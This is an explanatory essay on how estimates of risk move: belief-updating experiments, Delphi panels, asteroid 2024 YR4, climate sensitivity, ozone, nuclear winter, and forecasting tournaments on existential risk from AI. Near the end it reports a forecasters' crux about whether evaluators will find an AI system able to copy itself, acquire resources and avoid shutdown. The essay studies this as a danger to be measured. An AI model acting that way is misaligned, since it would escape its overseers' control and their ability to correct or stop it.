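Suppose a person whose credence in a claim is 50% hears one argument for it and one against, each with a strength of 0.5, meaning that it moves their credence halfway to 100% or to 0%. If they hear the argument for the claim first, their credence rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If they hear it second, their credence falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. A Bayesian would end at the same credence in either order.

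In Hogarth and Einhorn's experiments, people who responded step by step to mixed evidence gave too much weight to the items that came last. Alison and Robert Ashton had found the same in 1988 among professional auditors. But order effects depend on the task. When people judge only once, at the end of a short series of simple items, the first items often have more influence, and in long series people may stop paying attention. Olsson mentions an experiment by Kaplan and Charles Miller in which people best recalled the persuasive arguments they had heard most recently, which would favour the last items even in a single final judgement.

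Under the averaging rule, each argument also multiplies the gap between two people's credences by 1 − s, so people who hear the same arguments converge whatever those arguments are. If Anna starts at 2% and Clara at 20%, and they hear the same ten arguments of strength 0.5 in the same order, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 0.02. Bayesians with the same two priors would stay 2.51 apart in log-odds. So if people with very different priors agree after reading the same mixed literature, the reason may simply be that averaging has erased the influence of their priors.

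Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people also overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. In their experiment, participants saw a card drawn from one of two decks and gave the probability that it came from each. The economists argue that people know which way to revise their estimates but are unsure how far, so they treat every signal as closer to typical strength than it is.

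Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone treats an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as if it were 1.29, and one with a ratio of 20 as if it were 4.2. Twenty independent weak arguments should raise a 2% credence to 12%, but would raise this person's to 77%. The same person would respond far too little to a single strong argument. Someone who reads a long list of weak arguments about a risk can therefore become much too confident, even if each mistake is small.

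### Delphi panels

The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and then answer again. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, they ranged from 167 to 360, though nobody could check whether the true number lay in that range.

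Convergence alone would not have shown that the median answer had improved. If every expert moves halfway towards the median, the spread halves and the median stays the same. The median improves only if something, such as better reasons, moves people in the right direction, or if those further from the truth revise more than those close to it.

Delphi seems to improve accuracy somewhat on questions whose answers researchers can check. In ten experiments that Dalkey reported in 1969, groups of 11 to 30 people answered about 350 questions. Anonymous feedback made the group's answer more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it less accurate. In a 1999 literature review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individuals in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary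 discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the improvements were.

Some of the convergence is conformity. In a 1975 study, M. Scheibe and colleagues gave Delphi participants false feedback, and the answers moved towards the false figures. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions repeatedly, some of them after seeing others' estimates. Seeing the estimates made the answers more alike and people more confident, but didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy. Feedback that includes reasons may do better than figures alone, since reasons give people a basis for deciding whether to change their answers.

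### How far the experiments support the simulations

The experiments support the simulations most clearly in showing that the effect of a discussion depends on who hears which arguments. Like-minded people become more extreme when they exchange new arguments, while opposed people in the same discussion tend to move closer. This fits Mäs and Flache's simulations, in which agents split only when they preferred similar partners. In Mäs and Flache's own discussion experiment with 96 people, exchanging arguments could divide participants even when nobody tried to distance themselves from opponents.

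There is also good evidence that people examine unwelcome arguments more closely. Kari Edwards and Edward Smith found in 1996 that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them, and judged them weaker. Dorst's claim that such scrutiny can be rational and still polarize people is much harder to test, because an experimenter would have to know what credence the evidence justified and show that participants couldn't have worked it out. Experiments on recall show that people forget arguments, but not that they forget them by the rule that divided the agents in Singer and colleagues' simulations.

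The experiments do not test the long-run results of Betz and Yu. A laboratory discussion usually involves a handful of arguments and ends within an hour or so, whereas Betz's agents agree only after arguments have excluded almost every position. Most of the accuracy results also come from questions whose answers researchers could look up. On such questions, some participants usually know roughly what the answer is, and others can often recognize it when they hear it. With a speculative risk, there may be no one in the group who knows roughly what the answer is, and if there is, the others might not recognize that this person is right.

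A closer test would use a technical question whose answer is known, but not to the participants, and which has dozens of arguments on both sides. Groups could discuss it for several weeks while researchers varied who heard which arguments and recorded every change in each person's estimate. This would show whether people's estimates stop changing, whether they converge, and how often either happens at a wrong answer.

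## How estimates moved for risks and quantities that were later measured

Scientists have sometimes published a series of estimates of the same risk or quantity and later learned the answer, or at least much more about it. These records show how real estimates move over weeks or decades. The clearest records concern asteroids, because astronomers recalculate the chance of an impact whenever they add observations and usually settle the question.

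### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate the area it hit. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy, each found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The figures below are NASA's, as given in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (NASA, 2025) and, for the last two rows, NASA (2026).

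| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | – |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | – |
| 29 January | 1.3% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | – | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | – | 0% |

The estimate for the Earth rose about sixtyfold in under eight weeks, then fell by a factor of almost 800 in six days. The estimate for the Moon was still rising when the Earth estimate fell, and it reached zero a year later.

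Astronomers know an asteroid's orbit only approximately, so they calculate a region of possible positions for the day of the close approach. For 2024 YR4, this region was long and thin because, as *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) explains, the plane of the orbit was well known but the asteroid's place along it was not. The paper independently put the chance of a Moon impact at 4.1%. The impact probability is the share of the region that the target covers, with likelier positions given more weight. As observations shorten the region, a target still inside it covers a larger share, so the probability rises. Once the region no longer reaches the target, the probability drops to nearly zero.

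We can check this with the Moon. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, measure the asteroid's position in 2032 along a line near the Earth. The orbit from spring 2025 put it at −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870 km. A normal curve gives this stretch a probability of 4.2%, close to NASA's 4.3%. If the best estimate had stayed at −269,000 km while the uncertainty shrank, the probability would have changed as follows:

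| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 46,000 km | 2.2% |
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,750 km | 4.3% |
| 2,875 km | 0.15% |

In practice, the best estimate moves too. In February 2026, the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. The data cut the standard deviation to 720 km and moved the best estimate to −280,610 km, about 28 standard deviations from the Moon. de Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years.

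### Predicting the path of an estimate

The three centres had the same observations and laws of motion but did not always agree. In late January 2025 they put the chance of an Earth impact at 0.5%, 0.89% and 0.99%. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, explains that they met to find the source of the differences, such as how much weight each gave to particular observations and which ones it rejected. Those choices were partly a matter of judgement. The centres kept their separate methods but became more consistent, and all three passed 1% on 27 January. At the peak, their estimates still ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%.

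The astronomers also predicted how the estimate would move. In January, Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, simulated future observations and found a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%. On 4 February, two weeks before the peak, he told other astronomers that it would probably end below 0.1% but could pass 20% in the worst case.

A coherent estimate has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its current value, so a 70% chance of passing 1% makes sense only if the estimate is already at least 0.7%. NASA's published figure was still 0.55% on 21 January, although the other two centres soon had higher ones. The simulation may have exaggerated the chance of a rise, or Farnocchia may have used information that the published figure did not yet include. A probable rise was no reason to publish a higher figure in advance, because the chance of a sudden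 collapse balanced it.

The estimate had little resilience at 3.1%, but astronomers knew which observations would change it and roughly when they would arrive. The asteroid would remain visible until April or May 2025, then be out of view until 2028. Waiting a few months would do little harm, so space agencies put off planning a mission to deflect it. According to Borzych, the radar specialist Lance Benner thought the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would probably have ruled out the impact early on, but it had collapsed in 2020.

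A similar alarm had occurred twenty years earlier. *NEOviz* (2024) reports that the estimated chance of the much larger asteroid Apophis hitting the Earth in 2029 rose from 0.02% to 2.7% on 27 December 2004. Within days, astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, which ruled out an impact in 2029 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). A much smaller chance of an impact in 2068 remained until radar observations ruled it out in 2021.

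Both asteroids are famous because their estimated chances of impact rose so far. Someone who gave 2024 YR4 a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth should have put the chance of that estimate ever reaching 3.1% at no more than 1.6%. But D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, notes that monitoring systems find hundreds of new asteroids with possible impacts every year. With that many asteroids, a few estimates should rise this much even if every estimate is coherent.

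D'Abramo proposes estimating a newly listed asteroid's chance of impact by dividing how often asteroids of its size hit the Earth by how often the monitoring systems list one. For Apophis, this gives less than one in a million, compared with the 1 in 38 that the systems calculated in 2004. His figure suits someone who knows only that an asteroid is on the list. Someone who has also seen the calculated probability should rely much more on that, because most listed asteroids never get near 1 in 38. If the calculations are well calibrated, about 1 in 38 of those that do should hit.

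Farnocchia instead uses the base rate to estimate how often a 1% alert should occur. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years. If about one in a hundred of the asteroids this size that reach a 1% impact probability goes on to hit, such an alert should occur roughly once in 50 years. The 99 misses for every hit would not mean that the warning system is faulty.

### When the stated uncertainty is too small

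Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope put the asteroid 2024 YR4 half a standard deviation from the position predicted from its earlier orbit, so the astronomers had judged their uncertainty well. Physicists measuring the constants of nature have often judged theirs less accurately.

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of physical constants with later and much more accurate ones. For each old value, the original error bars implied a range that should have had a 98% chance of containing the later value. The later value fell outside that range for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, instead of the expected 2%. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, it fell outside between 7% and 57% of the time, with a median of 14%. If the errors followed a normal curve, a rate of 14% would mean that the true uncertainty was about 1.6 times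 what the physicists had stated.

The speed of light is one example of an estimate that became less accurate as measurements accumulated. In 1929, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 km per second, give or take 4. By 1941, after several new measurements, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4, and wrote that the value had at last settled into a fairly satisfactory steady state. Other physicists largely agreed with his estimate. The modern value is 299,792.458, so his 1929 figure was off by 3.5 km per second and his 1941 figure by 16.5, more than four times the stated error.

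One cause is that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not errors that the experiments share, much as overlapping arguments add little to one another. Henrion and Fischhoff also suggested that physicists look harder for mistakes when a result differs from the accepted value, and stop once it agrees. Each new result then seems to confirm the earlier ones, even though they partly determined it.

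People assessing speculative risks have fewer ways to find such faults than physicists do, so we should expect their stated ranges to be too narrow as well. We can't work out from the study how much too narrow, because a physicist's error bar describes a particular measurement, while a range for the risk from a new technology is often little more than a judgement about other people's arguments.

### Forty years of climate sensitivity

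Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C. Syukuro Manabe, whose model gave 2°C, later recalled where the range came from. The other main model, by James Hansen, gave 4°C, and Charney took half a degree off the lower figure and added half a degree to the higher one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has revised the estimate since then:

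| Year | Source | Likely range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 1990 | First IPCC assessment | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2007 | Fourth IPCC assessment | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2013 | Fifth IPCC assessment | 1.5–4.5°C | none agreed |
| 2021 | Sixth IPCC assessment | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The same range did not always represent the same confidence. A range given as a "probable error" has, strictly, a 50% chance of containing the true value, while one the IPCC calls "likely" has at least a 66% chance. Scientists may therefore have become somewhat more confident during decades when the published numbers hardly changed.

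Progress was slow partly because of how feedbacks work. Warming adds water vapour to the air and changes the clouds, and both cause further changes in temperature. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, gives 1.2°C as the warming from doubled carbon dioxide without any feedbacks. If feedbacks return a fraction f of each degree of warming as further warming, the total is

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

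The sensitivity is 2.4°C when f is 0.5, 3°C when f is 0.6, and 4°C when f is 0.7. A modest, symmetrical uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a long tail of high sensitivities, which is where Ord saw much of the existential risk from climate change.

The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2007. It widened the range again in 2013, after several studies of warming since the nineteenth century suggested low values. Later research found that such studies can underestimate the sensitivity, because the oceans had warmed in an uneven pattern that temporarily weakened some feedbacks. If the sixth assessment is right, the 2013 revision moved the lower end of the range further from the true value.

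The 2021 range drew heavily on a 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues. They used Bayes' rule to combine studies of individual feedbacks, the historical record of warming, and evidence from much older changes in climate. Each kind of evidence alone left a wide range, but a very low or very high sensitivity would require all three to be misleading in the same direction. They put the sensitivity at 2.6–3.9°C with 66% probability. That range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C when they treated parts of the evidence as weaker than they seemed or changed the starting assumptions.

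Experts still don't fully agree on climate sensitivity. In 2024, Vincent Cooper and colleagues used new evidence from the last ice age to lower the best estimate slightly, to 2.9°C. In 2025, Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.5°C, which is above the IPCC's likely range. The mainstream estimate has become more resilient, but nobody has yet measured climate sensitivity the way astronomers measured the path of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

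### Learning in the wrong direction

In 2008, Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called it "negative learning" when new information leads scientists' beliefs away from the right answer over time. Their examples include the West Antarctic ice sheet, forecasts of population and energy use, and ozone depletion.

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine there and destroy ozone. A series of National Academy of Sciences reports estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if people kept emitting CFCs at about the rates of the 1970s:

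| Report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

These changes followed improvements in chemistry. For example, the estimate rose in 1979 largely because chemists had found that one important reaction was much faster than they had thought. Further laboratory measurements then lowered the estimate, and by 1984 a reasonable reader could conclude that scientists had overestimated the danger.

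In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The models had included only reactions between gases. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, chlorine compounds also react on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turns them into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns. Measuring the speeds of the gas reactions more accurately could not have revealed these surface reactions.

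A regional ozone loss in one season is not directly comparable with a global average. But by the early 1990s, average global ozone had also fallen by about 5%, partly because of a volcanic eruption. That was already more than the long-run loss the 1984 report had projected.

Even someone who weighs every consideration correctly will normally move away from the truth at times. Negative learning is worse, because further research of the same kind doesn't correct it. The chemists calculated ozone loss by assuming that their list of reactions was complete, so each improvement made the answer more precise but didn't make the list more likely to be complete. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, they were refining the probability given that the argument was sound.

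Oppenheimer and colleagues built a Bayesian model of the same problem for climate change and found that negative learning could lead to bad decisions and large losses. People can identify negative learning with confidence only in hindsight, because it looks like ordinary progress while it is happening. From 1979 to 1984, the falling estimates resembled those for an asteroid that is going to miss.

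### Nuclear winter

Estimates of nuclear winter have moved in both directions, and nobody has been able to test them fully. In theory, soot from cities set on fire by a nuclear war would fill the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a 5,000-megaton war would lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C within weeks, even in summer. Their model treated the atmosphere as one vertical column, with no winds to spread the smoke and no oceans to warm the land.

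More realistic models soon gave milder results. In 1986, Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the effects would be closer to a "nuclear fall" than a nuclear winter, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable. By 1990, Turco and Sagan's team also estimated less cooling, an average of 10–20°C in summer in the northern mid-latitudes, about half of what its first paper implied.

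In 2007, Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model to simulate a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the atmosphere. In the simulation, the global average temperature fell by 7–8°C for several years and was still 4°C below normal after a decade. Large parts of North America cooled by more than 20°C in summer. The models of the 1980s had covered only a short period and the lower atmosphere. In the new model, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it so high that rain could not wash it out. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war of this size between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

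Observations of smoke have given mixed evidence on whether it rises high enough to affect the climate. Sagan had warned that oil fires in Kuwait would seriously affect the climate of South Asia, but when Iraqi forces set fire to the wells in 1991, the smoke stayed low and had little effect outside the region. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in western Canada rose from about 12 km to 23 km within two months because sunlight heated the soot in it.

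The main dispute now is over how much soot would get that high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a fire after a nuclear explosion over a suburban area. They concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group assumed. Robock and others replied that the simulated area contained much less to burn than a dense city. Climate modellers have come to broadly agree on what a given amount of soot would do, but the estimate of the overall risk remains unsettled because it also depends on how cities burn. It depends too on the chance of a war and the choice of targets, which climate models cannot estimate.

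### Lowering a risk and learning that it is lower

An estimate of a risk can fall because the risk itself has shrunk or because people have learned that it was always smaller than they thought. Ord draws this distinction while reviewing the estimates in his book *The Precipice*, and both reasons apply to climate change. He credits people's response to the threat with lowering the risk by moving emissions away from the worst path that climate researchers had studied. The narrower range for climate sensitivity showed that warming as extreme as some had feared had always been less likely than they thought.

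The estimated risk from the asteroid changed only because of new information, since its orbit stayed the same throughout. The risk to the ozone layer changed mostly because people acted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and then phased out CFCs, and the layer is slowly recovering. The success of that response is why some people now say the ozone scare came to nothing. The risk of nuclear winter changed in both ways. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and research has changed the estimated effects of a given war. Ord now thinks that arsenals will probably grow again, so action may also raise this risk.

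It can be hard to tell how much each cause contributed to a fall in estimated risk. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that the worst emissions path was never a likely outcome and that researchers should not have presented it as business as usual. If they are right, part of the fall that Ord attributes to action was a correction to the original forecast.

A lower estimate today doesn't show by itself whether earlier warnings were exaggerated, because the risk may have fallen when governments acted. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments don't regulate it and a 1% chance if they do, and there is a 70% chance they will. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. If governments do regulate it, the estimate should fall to 1%, but someone who had warned of a 10% risk without regulation would still have been right, and so would someone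 who had put the overall risk at 3.7%.

### Which cases reach the record

The risks that people have measured are not a fair sample of speculative risks. Astronomers could resolve the question of asteroid 2024 YR4 because they knew the laws of motion, could calculate what each observation would contribute, and faced nothing that reacted to their forecasts. A risk is speculative largely because such conditions are missing. Garfinkel's contrast between risks people can analyse and those they can't gives a reason to expect that most of the estimates that fall to nearly zero will be for risks people can analyse. We can't infer from the record of those risks how large the others are. The record also can't include a case in which humanity died out, however common or rare such dangers may be.

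Remembered false alarms are also not a fair sample of warnings. People tend to remember the disaster when a warning comes true, but when a warning leads to action that works, it can look as if nothing was ever wrong. Suppose experts give forty warnings, ten of which concern real dangers, and action prevents six of the ten disasters. A historian who counts only the four disasters that happened will conclude that 10% of the warnings were justified, when the true figure is 25%.

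In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They found only four that clearly were, including the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not yet settled. The report was sympathetic to precaution, and stricter judges might have counted more false alarms. Either count can't show how often warnings in general are mistaken, because critics chose the cases for looking like false alarms.

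## What experts' estimates of catastrophic risk have done

Forecasters of world politics often learn within months whether they were right, but people who estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 cannot. Researchers have studied how both groups revise their estimates, and several projects have tried to bring experts' estimates of catastrophic risk closer together by having the experts argue at length.

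### Forecasters who learn the answer

Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers for the Good Judgment Project made over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics. Half of the questions closed within about 81 days. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reported how 515 of these volunteers changed their estimates. The most accurate made frequent, small changes, while the least accurate tended to make rare, large changes or re-enter their previous figure.

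The average forecaster in the study gave two forecasts per question, and the second differed from the first by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, whom the project chose from the top 2% each year and put into teams, gave 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by an average of 11 points each time. If every change had been of average size, total movement as Augenblick and Rabin measure it would have been similar for the two groups, at about 0.04 per question for ordinary forecasters and 0.05 for superforecasters.

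Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. Those who made frequent changes began no better than anyone else but finished with better forecasts. Making smaller changes doesn't necessarily make a person more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger, the sizes people had chosen were close to the best. Changes 20–30% larger would have reduced the error by about 0.3%.

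Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts from the same project moved 20% too much. The two results are compatible because an estimate can swing back and forth too much and still end slightly too close to where it began.

The volunteers could see their scores and rankings throughout each season. Someone forecasting the year 2100 gets no such feedback and may repeat the same mistake for a whole career.

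### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasons.

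Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions about years after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how well they predicted those groups' answers. This rewards people for knowing what others think, which is useful only if the others are roughly right. Participants could also win prizes for writing persuasive reasons.

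According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert in a forecasting tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

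The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives these final medians for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
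| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" after four months of discussion in which participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. Even the most active participants mostly kept their views, although they could earn money by persuading others.

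The two groups did agree where they had a clear record to work from. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that both gave similar forecasts of global warming, and that they began to disagree on things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. We would expect this if the evidence on those risks is too weak to overcome people's priors.

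### Were they looking for confirmation?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the lack of movement is puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence about the future. It is less puzzling, they argue, if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be proved wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

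The first observation is weak evidence of bias. Someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses humans should give a high estimate for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024, and Bayesians with different priors need not converge. The second observation fits the explanation better, because people who follow the evidence have no obvious reason to overestimate how many others agree with them. But they could also make this mistake if they mostly talk to people who share their concern.

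Participants who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested more ordinary reasons. One said that comments often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had never seen a written exchange of this kind change anyone's mind and had wanted to arrange calls. A third wondered whether being on a team had made people stubborn. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with. If the sceptics never heard the best arguments, we can infer little about those arguments from the sceptics' failure to respond.

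The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that specialists willing to spend months on such a project are unusually open to strange ideas, which could raise their estimates.

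The estimates may depend on the format of the question. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views. But in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Both groups in the tournament answered questions in the same format, so the format alone probably doesn't explain their disagreement, but it makes their exact figures less reliable.

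### What the first results showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

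| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But they are far from independent, because faster progress in general would improve all four. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the correction for overlapping arguments reduces the ratio to about 5.

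Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

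The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk in 2100 were all close to zero. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because someone can predict test scores well without knowing what a very capable AI system would do.

Faster progress should still affect the superforecasters' estimates if they thought powerful AI was a long way off. A survey after the tournament asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms society to a similar degree. Hadshar gives these medians for people who answered the survey:

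| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. If the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have more than quadrupled but stayed below the one the experts gave without that assumption. Expecting faster progress would therefore not have been enough to bring the groups together. However, the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from six to a little over two when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200.

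### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI read background material, wrote to one another and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

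Lohn used these two groups' estimates to illustrate Belief and Plausibility. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left humanity extremely poor or small in number for at least a million years.

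The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.81 to 5.34. Some of that narrowing came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The sceptics had heard the arguments, and both groups could summarize each other's views well, during the project and in later surveys. They also agreed on much that people often assume they dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%.

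The groups disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues found different expectations about four things:

- how long AI would take to surpass humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would remain, even for an advanced AI, to kill everyone
- how well society would respond.

Worried participants gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the sceptics' median was 2450.

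The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make human life very unhappy, and the sceptics gave 30%. This question covered more outcomes as well as more time, so we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Many of the sceptics also regarded their own estimates as alarmingly high. They and the worried group might therefore support some of the same precautions, even though their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of more than 100.

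The project shows that people who understand each other's views can argue for many hours and still disagree almost as much as before. The institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so the project doesn't show how a typical sceptic would respond.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most would have answers by 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

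A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimates, because they wanted demonstrations of danger more than theoretical arguments. If years of further progress produced no such finding, the worried group would become less worried. Either result could bring the groups closer, but not by much. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried expert, the expected gap would fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

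The two groups were mostly uncertain about different things:

| | Questions that mattered most |
|---|---|
| Worried group | Progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend |
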